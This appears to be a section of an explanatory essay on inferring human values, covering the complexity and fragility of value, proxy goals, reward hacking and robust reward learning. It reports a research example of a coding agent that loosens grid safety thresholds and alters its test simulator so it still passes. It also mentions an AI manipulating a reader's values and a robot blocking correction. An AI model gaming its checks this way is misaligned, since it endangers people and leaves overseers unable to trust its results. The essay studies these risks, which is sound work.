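In the orchard, the true goal took one word, "red" or "sweet". A person's goals over a whole life may take much longer to describe, and a preference for short descriptions would then count against the true one. Suppose a complete account of someone's values takes 8,000 bits, and a version that omits their concern for privacy takes 7,900. If privacy made no difference to any recorded choice, both versions fit equally well, and a prior that halves with each extra bit favours the shorter one by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1. If each choice in which privacy matters provides about 6.6 bits of evidence, as the choices between sour red apples and sweet green ones did, 16 such choices would be enough to outweigh that prior. But the observer would need to see such choices for every part of the person's values that a shorter description could omit.

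### The complexity of value thesis

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that human values have a long description in this sense. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, states the thesis as "There's no simple and non-meta solution to AI preferences". "Simple" here means low Kolmogorov complexity. A "meta" solution is indirect, such as having an AI ask people about unclear cases or work out what they would want after reflection. Under this thesis, a short indirect solution is still possible, but no one could write a short goal directly into a machine, let it act without looking at people again, and get an acceptable result.

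In the entry's more exact version, the thesis is true if people have no reliable way, using feasible and acceptable methods, to find a short direct goal that would achieve enough of what is valuable. A short description could therefore exist and still be useless. Arbital's example is a machine with about 100 states that re-runs whole evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. This short program would pick out human values, but running it would take an unrealistic amount of computing power and destroy vast numbers of minds.

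The entry contrasts values with factual knowledge. Evolution selected for people who could find fruit and avoid poisonous snakes, and their descendants used the same abilities to discover general relativity. This was possible because learning about the world has a simple core, roughly "prefer simple hypotheses that match the evidence". If values have no such core, someone who has learned what a person prefers in several kinds of situation may still be wrong about what that person prefers in a new kind.

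### Why values might be long

Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument in *Thou Art Godshatter* is that natural selection favours genes by a single standard but gave humans rewards for many different things. The standard is inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, including through relatives. Early brains couldn't work out that eating fat in autumn would help them have offspring in summer, so selection gave them rewards for things that usually went along with reproduction, such as sweet food, sex, allies and new discoveries. When humans later became able to plan, they planned how to get these things. That is why people use contraception and eat sweets, and why hardly anyone tries to maximise copies of their genes.

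This is a good reason to expect many separate values, but a list of them can still be short in bits. Suppose a person has 50 separate drives, and the describer already shares the person's 131,072 concepts, so that a 17-bit pointer can pick out any one of them, as in the earlier example. Naming the drives takes 850 bits, and giving each a 10-bit weight adds 500. The description is long only if labels such as "friendship" and "freedom" leave out much of what people care about.

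Yudkowsky thinks human values have no short description. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. We might try to shorten the list by saying that people value freedom only because it makes them happy. Arbital suggests testing this by imagining a very powerful agent that cares only about happiness. The agent would have no use for freedom, because it could produce more happiness by creating huge numbers of brains and setting each to maximum pleasure. Anyone who finds this outcome disappointing values something besides happiness.

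Adding conditions to "happiness" raises further questions. In an imagined conversation in the same entry, someone asks an AI for worthwhile happiness. The AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person living in a perfect simulation. The person explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what a good relationship is. None of the answers follows from the earlier ones.

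In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be as far from the building's centre as possible. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The user could rule out explosions, but then she might fall from a window and break her neck. The user also cares about burns and trauma, and would rather not lose the family dog. Yudkowsky grants that a finite description would cover every judgement the user would make, but sees no reason to expect it to be short.

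### Long descriptions and incompressible ones

The first million digits of π would fill a thick book, yet a short program can print them. Human values could likewise seem to need a long description but have a short one that nobody has noticed. Arbital argues that we should expect clever attempts to compress values to fail, because most strings can't be compressed much. For example, fewer than one in 10²³ strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes.

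The counting argument applies to strings chosen at random, and human values aren't produced at random. Most texts and photographs compress by far more than 1%, because the processes that produce them repeat the same patterns. Evolution and upbringing may also repeat patterns. Failed attempts to describe values briefly are better evidence that no short description exists. Jeremy Bentham tried to reduce all value to pleasure, and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber tried to reduce it to progress in compressing what we perceive. Many people reject both. But as with the search for a formula that derives preferences from behaviour, past failure is only weak evidence that success is impossible.

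Whether human values have a short description may make little difference to an observer with limited computing power. If the only short description requires simulating evolution, the observer needs a longer one that is quick enough to use.

### Values that people would keep

Wei Dai, a programmer who writes about decision theory and ethics, accepts that our motives are complex but doubts that this tells us what we would endorse. After enough reflection, a person might reach what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, where their general principles and particular judgements agree. By then they might have dropped many of their present urges as mere habits.

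Dai considers boredom. Most people would dislike a future in which everyone enjoyed the same thing over and over. The only reason Dai could still find for this dislike was probably a wish to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge, and Dai didn't want to base lasting values on that. The evolutionary argument explains why people get bored, but it doesn't show that they would choose to keep boredom.

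One reply was that we need special evidence before taking simple values seriously, because they are a tiny fraction of all possible values and evolution didn't build the brain around a clean, explicit goal. Dai answered that some of the brain's complexity is clearly irrelevant, such as the involuntary swearing of some people with Tourette's syndrome, so we also need an argument that much of the rest is relevant. Neither had a way to measure how much of the complexity is relevant.

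Another critic pointed out that even utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise well-being, isn't as simple as it sounds. Its followers have to decide whether to add up well-being or average it, how to compare infinite worlds, and whether a program feels ten times as much pleasure if it stores a reward ten times as large. Twenty yes-or-no decisions would add only 20 bits to the description, but specifying which physical processes count as pleasure could take far more.

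Reflection may also lead different people to different values. Someone who distrusts simplification might start by protecting the details of their values, while someone who likes tidy principles might start by discarding those details. Both could reach stable values, with a long description for the first person and a short one for the second, so there may be no single answer for all humans.

The length of a person's true goal can therefore differ greatly depending on whether "true goal" means what they want or what they would endorse. The endorsed goal may fit the person's behaviour badly, because that behaviour still reflects the boredom and other urges they would give up. So even if the endorsed goal is short, choosing the shortest goal that fits the behaviour may not find it.

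### Values that grow with resources

Dai argues in *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* that complex values could still lead to a simple future. Most of our desires are easy to satisfy. For example, a person can only listen to so much music. A few desires may have no such limit. If someone had the resources of a galaxy, those few might determine how almost all of the resources were used, and a goal that contained only them would achieve nearly all that the person wanted.

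Suppose someone has 20 ordinary values, each worth at most 50 points, and also gives one point to every happy life. In a village of 100 happy people, the ordinary values provide up to 1,000 of the 1,100 points. In a galaxy with a trillion happy lives, they provide at most about a billionth of the total. The short goal "maximise happy lives" would therefore leave out almost nothing this person values in the galaxy, though it could leave out most of what they value in the village.

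This works only if the values are added together. If happy lives count only to the extent that the ordinary values are also satisfied, the values are multiplied, and leaving some out could lose everything. Dai raises that possibility and is unsure whether human values are additive. Even if they are, an observer has records only from the village, where the ordinary values explain most of what people do. There is no behaviour from which to infer the short goal at the scale where it would be a good guide.

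### The genome as an upper bound

Whatever part of our values is innate must come from what a fertilised egg contains, mostly its genome. A genome has about 3 billion positions, each holding one of four chemical letters. Each letter takes two bits, so the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. *Evolution could encode the brain in DNA* gives 1.5 gigabytes because it counts the copies from both parents, but the two copies are nearly identical.

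Much of the genome may do nothing. Estimates of the functional share range from about 8%, if only DNA that selection has preserved across mammals counts, to about 80%, if DNA with any biochemical activity counts. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* (2022) uses 10 to 15%, which gives 75 to 115 megabytes, and some of that describes organs other than the brain.

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to show that the limit on meaningful genetic information is smaller than the whole genome. If two parents have 16 children and two survive, selection keeps one child in eight, which adds at most 3 bits of information per generation. Mutations keep destroying information, so selection can maintain only a limited amount, which Yudkowsky put at 25 megabytes. But when Dai rewrote the accompanying simulation, the limit grew with the inverse square of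 the mutation rate, so halving the rate quadrupled the limit. If this result holds in general, the 25-megabyte figure is wrong and the whole genome could be meaningful.

A genome's size in megabytes also measures storage space, which can differ greatly from the length of the shortest program that produces the same result. Asimov Press' *How Much Information is in DNA?* argues that the intuitive idea of a genome's information needs a different definition of a bit, and that current science can't measure information defined that way.

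None of these figures shows that innate values have a short description. Even 25 megabytes is 200 million bits, enough for a description that fits on a page or one that fills several long books. But the genome is too small to hold a separate verdict on every possible situation, so evolution must have supplied something more compact, such as drives and ways of learning.

The bound also doesn't apply to values that people learn. *Is your brain more complicated than your fridge?* explains that the length of a description of an adult brain is limited by the data in the egg plus the relevant data that came in after conception. For example, Mollica and Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that a speaker learns about 1.5 megabytes of information about their language, mostly the meanings of words. A person's religion, loyalty to a football club or idea of good manners also depends on information that no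 genome contains. A short set of innate learning rules could therefore produce values with a long description.

### Indirect specifications

"Do whatever this person would endorse after careful thought" is a single sentence, and an observer with an accurate model of the person might need only a few more bits to turn it into a full account of their values. The conditional description length would then be small even if the values take millions of bits to describe from scratch. Another Arbital entry calls it plausible that a rule for working out human values from evidence is much shorter than the values themselves. It adds that, as of 2017, critics had immediately found faults in every formal proposal for such a rule.

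One difficulty is that what people endorse depends on what they hear first. In the comments on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a participant imagined a hostile AI posting an inspiring story online that leads a reader to change their values in the AI's favour. If the reader's values are whatever their own reflection leads to, it is hard to say what went wrong. Yudkowsky replied that we could object to any false impression the story gave. If it gave none, he suggested, we could consider the versions of the reader who would have heard other arguments, and reject the result if nearly all of them would think it worthless. This seems sensible, but it makes the description of human values longer and adds a normative assumption about which changes of mind count.

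The observer must also separate the person's goals from their weaknesses, and even a perfect simulation of the dieter's brain wouldn't show which are which. The word "endorse" is a short description only for an observer who already knows how to tell them apart.

Even a correct indirect specification may give the observer very little information. The household robot could describe its task as "bring the apples this person would endorse", which is short and true but doesn't specify whether to bring red apples or sweet ones. The same description would be true for someone who wants sour apples, so the robot can't use it to predict a particular choice until it learns more about the person. Its model of the person has to contain the missing information, which inferring the goal was supposed to provide.

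### What language models change

A large language model learns a great deal about what people value by learning to predict text they wrote. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should change people's estimates of how hard it is to specify human values. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else. Barnett concluded that engineers would soon have an explicit function that could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person.

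Barnett argued that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had expected it to be hard to obtain a function for human values that people can consult, and that GPT-4 came close to being one. He didn't say they had predicted that machines would fail to understand human values, which is a different claim because a machine might understand those values but lie about them or stay silent.

Yudkowsky replied in the discussion of Barnett's post that he had never expected advanced AI to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thought the difficulty was making the AI prefer what people prefer, and that the complexity of values made this harder. In a preface added in 2024 to his essay on wishes, he wrote that the essay was about how much information an AI's goals would need to contain, not what an AI could predict.

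Another participant restated the dispute in terms of description length. Yudkowsky's side held that human values are a small target that nobody would hit by chance, while Barnett's side held that a very short program now points to them: "call GPT and ask it what's good". Barnett accepted this summary as reasonable. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the system that makes the decision.

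The two sides are partly talking about different lengths. A complete description has to include the language model as well as the instruction to call it. A model with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes 20 gigabytes, more than 25 times the 750 megabytes of the human genome. Most of the information in the model concerns things other than values, so its size is only an upper bound on the complexity of the values it describes, but it doesn't support the view that values are simple. Language models do show that a machine can learn much of the information about human values from text, and that a short instruction can then refer to it.

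A good model of what people usually want helps an observer infer one person's goals, because the observer only needs to describe how that person differs, for example "like most people, but vegetarian and fond of solitude". "Sweet" might also have a shorter description than "red" under this model, but only in Carlsmith's trivial sense, in which "simple" just means "probable".

Knowledge also makes the wrong goals easier to describe. A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that the better a system's model of the world is, the fewer bits it takes to specify anything in it. A system that can refer to "what this person would endorse" can also refer to "what this person would approve of if asked today" or "what would get a high rating". If knowledge shortens the description of the right goal from a million bits to 30, but shortens that of a rival that fits the same data from a thousand bits to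 25, a simplicity prior still favours the rival, though only by 32 to 1. A modest amount of evidence could then reverse that, if the observer sees situations where the two goals lead to different choices.

### Goals that people invent

Most of this debate relies on imagined cases, but *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson et al., 2025) studied goals that real people came up with. Participants invented games for one player in a simulated room with objects such as balls and blocks, and said how to score them. The researchers then translated each game into a program that scores a record of someone playing. A program could combine several conditions and require events in a particular order.

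The programs are fairly compact, but they are written in a language designed for such games, with ready-made commands for actions such as holding an object or putting it in a container. Describing the same games in terms of pixels would require far longer programs. The study therefore supports the view that many everyday goals have short descriptions for someone who shares the relevant concepts, but it provides little evidence about how long the descriptions would be without those concepts.

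Davidson and colleagues also built a system that invents new games. They trained it to tell people's games from randomly altered versions, so it learned which combinations of conditions make sense together instead of just looking for the shortest program. When its games resembled the human examples in structure, human judges couldn't tell the two apart. The system's scores also predicted which games people would find more fun and more human-like. For goals of this kind, knowing what people tend to invent helped in judging what is plausible.

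These are goals for a few minutes of play, and the programs leave out why anyone would want to play. A complete account of a player's values would have to explain why the player would stop if a child wandered into the room.

### One good or many

Philosophers have long disagreed about how many basic values there are. Monists hold that only one kind of thing is good in itself. Classical utilitarians such as Bentham say that it is happiness and that everything else is good only as a means to it. W. D. Ross defended pluralism in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, showing gratitude and not harming others. In his view, none of these reduces to another and no formula ranks them, so we have to use judgement when they conflict.

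Ross also asked readers to compare two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one full of virtuous people and the other full of vicious ones. If the first is better, pleasure can't be the only good. A utilitarian can answer that virtue usually makes people happier, and that our intuitions don't adjust properly when an example says the two worlds contain equal pleasure. The imaginary agent that fills the universe with happy brains raises the same question, and the utilitarian can give a similar answer or accept that such a universe would be good.

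Simplicity seems to favour the utilitarian, since one principle is shorter than a list. But the minimum description length rule also counts the judgements that a theory gets wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utilitarian theory takes 200 bits and conflicts with 10% of people's considered judgements, while a pluralist theory takes 500 bits and conflicts with 1%. For 200 judgements, the totals are about 294 bits and 516 bits, so the utilitarian theory wins. For 1,000 judgements, they are about 669 and 581, and the pluralist theory wins. Ross thought that fitting the facts matters more than simplicity, and with enough judgements the rule agrees. (Ross's actual theory would need more bits, because it leaves conflicts between duties to judgement, and someone would have to write those judgements down.)

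The utilitarian may deny that the 10% are evidence against the theory. Perhaps people make those judgements because they favour their own group or ignore large numbers, in which case a good theory should not fit them. We would then have to decide which judgements are mistakes before comparing the theories, and we can't do that by measuring description length. Similarly, an observer must decide which of the dieter's choices are mistakes before inferring the dieter's goal.

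Whether simplicity should count at all may depend on what morality is. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in the discussion of Dai's post that if moral truths are part of the basic structure of reality, as some moral realists believe, Occam's razor may apply to them as it does to physics and favour simple values. If they depend on human nature, they can be complex because human nature is, without violating Occam's razor. Ord warned against dismissing the combination of moral realism and simple values, citing a survey in which 56% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 28% towards anti-realism. Among specialists in the nature of morality, the figures were closer, at 42.5% and 38.2%. But a moral realist can also be a pluralist, as Ross was, so the survey doesn't show how many philosophers think values are simple.

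In the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions*, Ord also argued that the fact that people aim at many things doesn't refute utilitarianism. Utilitarians claim that happiness is what makes a person's life go better, whatever the person aims at. Ord gave the example of someone whose brain malfunction makes them sincerely try to lose their friends, knowledge and happiness. They value this outcome, but it isn't good for them. Yudkowsky asked why someone who had carefully considered and rejected the view that happiness is the only good should accept being told otherwise. Ord had some doubts about this view too, but thought nobody in the discussion had refuted it.

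If Ord's distinction is right, monism could be true without making goal inference any easier. An observer is trying to find out what a person wants or would endorse, and people can want and endorse many things even if only one of those things is good for them.

### Long goals can be learned

A goal can have a long description and still be possible to learn. Neural networks learn to recognise cats in photographs from examples, although nobody can write down a rule for doing it. Longer descriptions need more data, and the Occam bound shows roughly how much more. For 95% confidence that a rule fitting every recorded choice has an error rate below 1%, the bound requires about 7,200 choices for a 100-bit rule, 555,000 for an 8,000-bit rule and 69 million for a million-bit rule. One person's shopping can't supply 69 million choices, but people share many of their values, so an observer can learn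 the common part from many people and from what they have written.

But a goal with a short description can be impossible to learn. The observer may be unable to find it, as when someone picks apples according to a pseudorandom sequence with a secret seed. Or the observer may be unable to distinguish it from another goal that fits the same choices, as with redness and sweetness in the old orchard.

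Arbital recognises that the data may fail to identify a long goal too. Even a large set of labelled examples may include no case where some part of a person's values makes a difference. For example, an observer could collect 69 million choices and learn nothing about the person's concern for privacy if none of those choices affected privacy.

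## What is lost when the inferred goal is too simple

How safe a goal is to act on is a separate question from how likely it is to be true. An inferred goal that leaves out privacy does little harm if an observer only uses it to predict more choices like those already recorded, but it may do a lot of harm if a robot acts on it somewhere new.

Suppose the household robot has to buy 100 apples before snow closes the roads, and the market has only sour red apples and sweet green ones. The robot assigns a 60% probability to the simplest goal that fits the record, which is to get red apples, and 40% to the goal of getting sweet ones. A full supply of the right apples is worth 100 points to the household, and half a supply is worth 80, because people can eat fewer apples. A winter with only the wrong apples is worth −100.

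| Purchase | If they want red (60%) | If they want sweet (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 red | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| 100 green | −100 | 100 | −20 |
| 50 of each | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Redness is more likely than not to be the true goal, so even a weighted vote among the goals would favour red apples. But buying half of each is worth four times as much. The robot would have to be more than 90% sure of redness before buying only red apples became the better choice, and if a winter with the wrong apples were worth −10,000, it would have to be more than 99.8% sure. (A good compromise isn't always available. If half a supply were worth only 10 points, buying only red apples would be the better gamble.)

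### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out one part of human values could lose almost everything of value. In his view, a future that isn't shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". One of his examples is a mind that has nearly all human values but not boredom, and so replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. Another is a mind that wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but doesn't care whether it really does either. The Alignment Forum's page on the complexity of value compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

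Yudkowsky claimed that more than one omission would be this bad, not that every omission would. He gave examples but not a full defence, which he said would draw on three quarters of his earlier posts. The examples also depend on what people would endorse. Someone who would give up boredom after reflection, as Wei Dai thought possible, might mind the first future less.

The number of bits by which a goal is wrong poorly predicts the damage it will do. *Formalizing the fragility of values* points out that putting a minus sign in front of a correct description of our values is essentially a one-bit change, yet it produces the worst possible outcome, while most small changes have small effects. A better predictor is the largest error in how the goal values any outcome the agent could bring about. If that error is at most ε, the agent's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the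 agent can overrate its choice by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. The fragility thesis therefore holds only if omissions from the goal cause errors that grow very large when a powerful agent changes the world.

### When a goal leaves out an attribute

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an omission does this much harm. In their model, L attributes describe everything about the world that a person cares about. The person's utility U is continuous and increases with each attribute. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is also continuous and increases with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum. The robot receives a proxy, a stand-in for the true goal, which depends on only J of the attributes (J < L) and increases with each of them. The robot then changes the world gradually to make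 the proxy as high as possible.

If the world settles into one state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one the proxy includes.

This may or may not leave the person worse off. To find out, take any level of utility u, however low, and consider all the possible states that give the person at least u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this set is bounded for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. If the set is unbounded for some u, there is a proxy that the robot can push as high as possible while the person's utility keeps returning to at least u. (The theorem requires the set to be compact, which here amounts to being bounded,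 because U and C are continuous.)

Suppose a person cares about comfort x and privacy y, both measured from today's level. Each extra unit of comfort costs a unit of privacy, for example because the robot installs more cameras, so x + y ≤ 0. The person's utility is

U = 10 − 8 × 2^(−x) − 2 × 2^(−y)

Each unit of comfort is worth half as much as the one before, and each loss of privacy hurts twice as much as the last. The robot's proxy includes only comfort.

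| Comfort (the proxy) | Privacy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −7 |
| 5 | −5 | −54 |
| 10 | −10 | −2,038 |

The robot first helps the person, then undoes that benefit, and then harms them without limit. The example meets the theorem's condition because keeping utility above a minimum limits how far comfort and privacy can each fall, and the shared budget then limits how far they can rise. If privacy could never fall below −2, the person would only end up back where they started. If the person's utility were simply x + y, the robot could trade privacy for comfort forever without making the person any worse off.

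Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition that is easier to check, based on each attribute's sensitivity, which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources used on it. Their theorem applies if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, if utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and if a unit of any attribute always requires at least some fixed amount of resources.

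"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy goal can include only two of these. Whichever two they chose, optimising the proxy eventually left the total value of all four lower than at the start.

The shortest goal that fits a record of choices is likely to be an incomplete proxy, because it omits any attribute that affected none of those choices.

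### How much information a safe goal needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider goals that depend only on outcomes and ask how many bits of information about people's preferences such a goal must contain before a very capable agent can safely optimise it. In one example, a coding agent runs an energy grid and earns reward for having few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. In this model the danger comes from the agent's competence, because an agent acting at random would hardly ever get a change to the code accepted.

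Under their assumptions,

bits needed ≥ D(V ‖ W) / p

V is the average true reward that counts as safe. W is half a standard deviation above the average result people get when a capable agent optimises a goal unrelated to their wishes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability W. p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is easiest to reach. The designer doesn't know which outcomes will be within reach, so the goal has to identify about 1/p safe ones.

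With V = 0.5 and W = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, a safe goal needs at least 2.3 million bits of information about what people want. A goal that takes 100 bits to write can't contain that much, unless the language it is written in already contains information about human values.

The bound assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that people dislike one house fire reveals nothing about the next. This comes close to assuming that values have no short description. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells that each have a single reward, independent of the other cells' rewards. They argue that this makes little difference, because if similar outcomes are reachable in the same circumstances, a whole cell is no easier to reach than one outcome in it. That seems doubtful for broad cells such as "everyone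 in the house is unharmed". If a capable agent could reach some cell half the time, the bound would fall below five bits. The result is therefore strong evidence against short goals only if values are as irregular as the model assumes.

### Safe and unsafe simplifications

A simpler reward function can sometimes replace the true one safely. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. An agent can increase the simpler reward while reducing the true one by switching from one of those policies to the other. Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

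| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy ranks the attic above the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy ranks attic and bedroom above the kitchen |

The last two rows have the same proxy, so its description is equally short in both. The proxy is safe for one person but unsafe for the other, who cares a little more about the kitchen. An observer cannot tell from the proxy alone which person they are dealing with.

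Skalse and colleagues define a simplification more strictly than a safe proxy. A simplification must treat as equal at least one pair of policies that the true reward ranks differently, but it can't reverse any ranking or break any tie. The proxy in the third row is a simplification because it only removes distinctions. The proxy in the first row isn't one, because it values the attic and the kitchen differently, while the person values them equally.

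The third row is safe only while the robot can't act at random. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a true value of 2 and a proxy score of 1. Cleaning the attic and the bedroom with a probability of 60% each has a true value of 1.5 but a proxy score of 1.2, so the two rewards rank these options in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the robot may choose from all stochastic policies (policies that can involve chance), two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant.

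The proof relies on visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take each action in each state. A policy's total reward is the sum of its visit counts, weighted by the reward function. Unless two reward functions rank all changes in those counts the same way, some small change raises one total and lowers the other, and a policy that can randomise its actions can make any such change. The same problem arises among policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, and among those that are nearly deterministic.

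More safe proxies are possible if the robot chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore never enough, since a second reward function can only rank them in the same order as the first, in the reverse order or equally.

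A safe simplification requires more. Let n be the number of independent directions in which the visit counts of the listed policies differ, and let m be the number of those directions that separate policies the true reward ranks equally. A simplification that isn't constant exists if and only if

m ≤ n − 2

In the cleaning example, the robot can vary three rooms independently, so n is 3. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, no two combinations of rooms are worth the same, so m is 0 and a safe simplification exists. If the true values are all 1, the person is indifferent to swapping the attic for the bedroom and to swapping the bedroom for the kitchen, so m is 2 and no safe simplification exists, even though this reward function is the easier of the two to write down.

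Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, since it counts any reversal, however small, even between policies an agent would never find. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable only if its best policy is truly worse than some reference policy, such as what the agent did before. In the third row, the proxy's best policy is to clean every room, which is also what the person wants most, so the proxy is not hackable under this definition.

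### Acting on the whole set

Since the length of a goal doesn't show whether it is safe, an observer might prefer not to choose one at all. The method of Lazzati and Metelli, which picks the action with the smallest worst-case loss, uses the whole feasible set F of rewards that fit the feedback. It selects the x that achieves

min over x of max over r in F of loss(r, x)

This number is also an upper bound on the actual loss if the true reward is in F. In the winter example, buying only red apples could be 200 points worse than the best purchase, while buying half of each is never more than 20 points worse. The robot can work this out without the 60% figure.

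Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the method to estimating how much more one policy is worth to someone than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences under the rewards in F and returns the midpoint. They prove that, with high probability, its error exceeds the best possible worst-case error by no more than a chosen tolerance. The amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies all the feedback by some margin.

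In a simulation, Alice drives along a road with balls, squares and triangles, which are worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The algorithm receives six pieces of feedback but not these values. Always steering right is actually worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left, but the feedback is consistent with any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm estimates the difference as 0.20, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. An observer who picked an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been wrong by up to 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't show which policy Alice prefers. The method's advantage is that it reveals this uncertainty, whereas choosing the simplest reward would have given one definite answer with no sign that the preference was unresolved.

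The guarantee depends on which rewards the set contains. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* shows that if rewards can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case loss can be infinite for every policy, so the method can't choose between them. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by keeping every reward between 0 and 1. The guarantee also fails if the set leaves out the true reward, perhaps because nobody thought to include privacy.

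Other papers apply similar ideas to different kinds of data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds the feasible set from several imperfect demonstrators and shows that it shrinks as demonstrators are added. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against every proxy sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

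### Stopping early and correcting mistakes

The comfort robot was helpful at first and harmful only later. Someone who stopped it after one unit of comfort would have gained 2 points, even though its goal leaves out privacy. Mild optimisation, which improves the proxy only up to a limit, might therefore make an overly simple goal safe.

This has some theoretical support. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), under fairly general conditions the true reward either keeps moving in one direction as optimisation gets stronger or reverses exactly once, at a "hacking threshold". Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however few bits a designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better than an agent with no information. This holds as long as some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better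 than others.

Both results show that a good stopping point can exist, but finding it requires knowledge of the true reward. In the table, the proxy rises steadily from 0 to 10, even after true utility starts to fall.

The person can supply that knowledge by watching the results and changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers an omitted attribute only to free resources for the proxy. At each step, the person makes the most sensitive attributes the proxy, lets the robot make a small change, and checks again. At the start of the example, comfort has a sensitivity of about 5.5 and privacy about 1.4, so the person asks for comfort. After one unit, both are about 2.8, and the person stops the robot at the best point.

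Correction also provides evidence that the original record lacked, because a person who objects to the cameras shows that privacy matters. But this works only if the person notices the loss, the robot changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and it doesn't stop them from intervening. Without the assumption of efficiency, a robot could destroy a lot of privacy for a tiny gain in comfort before anyone reacted. Someone preparing for that worst case would switch the robot off immediately.

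Another approach is to forbid the robot from changing anything the proxy leaves out. Any gain in the proxy is then a real gain. But the robot would need to know what the proxy leaves out, and in this example it couldn't do anything, since more comfort always means less privacy.

### Goals that are too complex

An observer who worries about omissions can also go wrong by adding a clause for everything that might matter. The person in the orchard who picked four green apples on comet days may have picked all four by mistake, and a robot that has learned a clause about comets will bring green apples whenever a comet appears.

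Overfitting does more damage when an agent compares many plans. Suppose a robot compares a million plans, one worth 3 points and the rest worth nothing. Its reward function is so flexible that it has fit chance patterns in the data, which add an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 to each plan's score. The best of the worthless plans will score nearly 5 by luck, so the robot will choose the good plan less than one time in 20. A simpler reward function with smaller random errors could do much better.

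Averaging helps with this kind of error. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes earlier work that averaged the parameters of several reward models to smooth out their individual mistakes. If averaging reduced the standard deviation in the example to 0.2, the best worthless plan would score only about 1 and the robot would almost always find the good one. But averaging can't restore an attribute that every model leaves out.

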